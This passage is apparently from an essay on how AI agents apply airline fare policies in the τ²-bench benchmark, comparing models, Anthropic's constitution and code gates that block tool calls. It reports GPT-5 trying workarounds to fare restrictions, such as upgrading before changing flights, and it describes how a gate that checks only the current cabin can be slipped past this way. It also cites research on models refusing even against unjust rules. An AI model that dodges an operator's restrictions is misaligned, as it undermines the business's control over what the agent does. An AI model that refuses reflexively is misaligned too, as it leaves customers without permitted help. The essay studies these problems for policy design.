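The scores measure agreement with the answer key, which was inconsistent. In task 13 the agent was supposed to transfer the customer to a human, and in task 29 it was supposed to change the flights. Kimi was the most cautious of the three, and GPT-5 tried workarounds most often. In one run of task 29, GPT-5 treated the cancellation conditions as limits on cancelling at all, and in another it treated them as limits on getting a refund.

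On the seven tasks that Cao considers ambiguous, GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of runs, compared with 64.5% on the remaining tasks. The gap was about 5 percentage points for the other two models. Part of the difference may come from how Cao selected the tasks, since he examined tasks that at least one model had failed. Results for the same model on the same task varied 1.62 times as much on the ambiguous tasks as on the others, which is stronger evidence than the gap in success rates.

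Refusing doesn't show a model understands a rule's purpose either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The study records separately whether a response gives usable help and whether it considers if the rule should be followed. An airline agent that turned away every basic economy customer would have passed Anthropic's task without considering the restriction's purpose.

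### Explaining the rules

A company could tell an agent the reason for a rule. Anthropic does this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

One of the constitution's examples involves an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather with customers and gives no reason. Claude should assume, as a new employee probably would, that the airline doesn't want to appear to be predicting delays. More generally, when a company's instructions don't cover a situation, Claude should be helpful within the spirit of those instructions.

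Explaining a rule's purpose helps an agent handle cases the rule doesn't cover. The airline could add one sentence to its policy, such as "We keep these fares fixed so that people who may need to change their plans buy economy from the start." An agent that understood this would recognise the problem with upgrading first, and with cancelling and rebooking, even if the policy listed neither workaround. If the explanation were instead "Changes cost us money, so we charge for them," the agent could offer the upgrade with more confidence.

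Without an explanation, the agent has to guess whether "within the spirit of the instructions" means finding a paid solution for the customer or respecting the restriction on cheap fares. Anthropic's successful test doesn't show that explanations would solve this, because the added wording worked as a broader rule. It specified which outcomes the model should prevent but not why the airline wanted to prevent them.

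Explanations also make an agent less predictable. The constitution acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. An auditor can check whether a ticket was in basic economy when the agent changed the flights. It is much harder to check whether the agent gave the right weight to the airline's reasons, and two careful auditors might disagree. A customer can also argue that the reason doesn't apply to them, and an agent that responds to reasons has to decide whether the customer is right. Schauer wanted rules to limit this kind of discretion.

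How much these disadvantages matter depends on what the agent can do. An airline could review a sample of disputed fare changes each week and refund anyone the agent treated unfairly. If a wrong decision can't be reversed, it makes more sense to accept a rule that sometimes doesn't suit the case.

### Policies compiled into code

Software can also enforce a policy from outside the agent. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, a program called a gate checks the request against coded rules and blocks the request if it breaks one. The rules refer mainly to tool names, the arguments the agent supplies (such as a reservation number) and database records.

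*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a gate of this kind to the τ²-bench airline. A language model translated the policy into 16 rules covering the six tools that change the database. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written checks, missing only that customers can't pay for a flight change with a travel certificate. Unlike the agent, the gate always gives the same answer for the same request and database, and sympathy for a customer doesn't affect it.

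But this gate checks each request against the current database. If a rule looks up the reservation's current cabin, it will block a flight change but allow the same change after an upgrade. Testing the gate against independently written rules may not reveal this. *NOMOS* (2026), which also compiles written policies into gates, counts violations with a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline rules. This is a sensible way to find translation mistakes, but if both sets of rules looked only at the current cabin, a flight change made after an upgrade would not count as a violation.

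Some rules don't fit into this vocabulary. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated booking service with 20 policies. Fixed tests could check 16 of them using the agent's responses, its tool requests and the database. The other four required judgement, for example about whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change or whether the agent had revealed internal pricing. *PolicyGuard* (2026) similarly separates requirements that a program can check by looking up data from those that depend on the conversation. The instruction to deny requests that violate the policy depends on the conversation, because a gate that blocks a forbidden change can't make the agent give the customer an honest explanation.

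Translation can introduce errors too. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration by a company that makes policy-enforcement software, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent on five airline tasks:

| How the policy was applied | Average score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| As text in the agent's instructions | 0.68 |
| As code translated by a language model | 0.78 |
| As code translated from a reworded policy | 0.84 |
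| As code tuned by hand | 1.00 |
| By Claude Opus 4.5 reviewing each request and the conversation so far | 1.00 |

Nine of the ten translations made the same mistake. If a customer had a business-class reservation they were allowed to cancel, the code also let them cancel a different basic-economy reservation. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The right outcome in all five tasks was to leave the database unchanged, so a gate that blocked every request would also have scored 1.00.

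Code works best when the tools record the facts that the rules depend on. Cao also found two ambiguities in the policy for τ²-bench's retail tasks, in which an agent handles orders for an online shop, but neither affected any results. For example, when an agent changes the items in an order, the order gets a new status and the tools reject further changes. Similarly, the airline's upgrade tool could save the original fare class, and the flight-change tool could check it. Someone at the airline would still have to decide whether a customer who has paid for an upgrade should be able to change flights.
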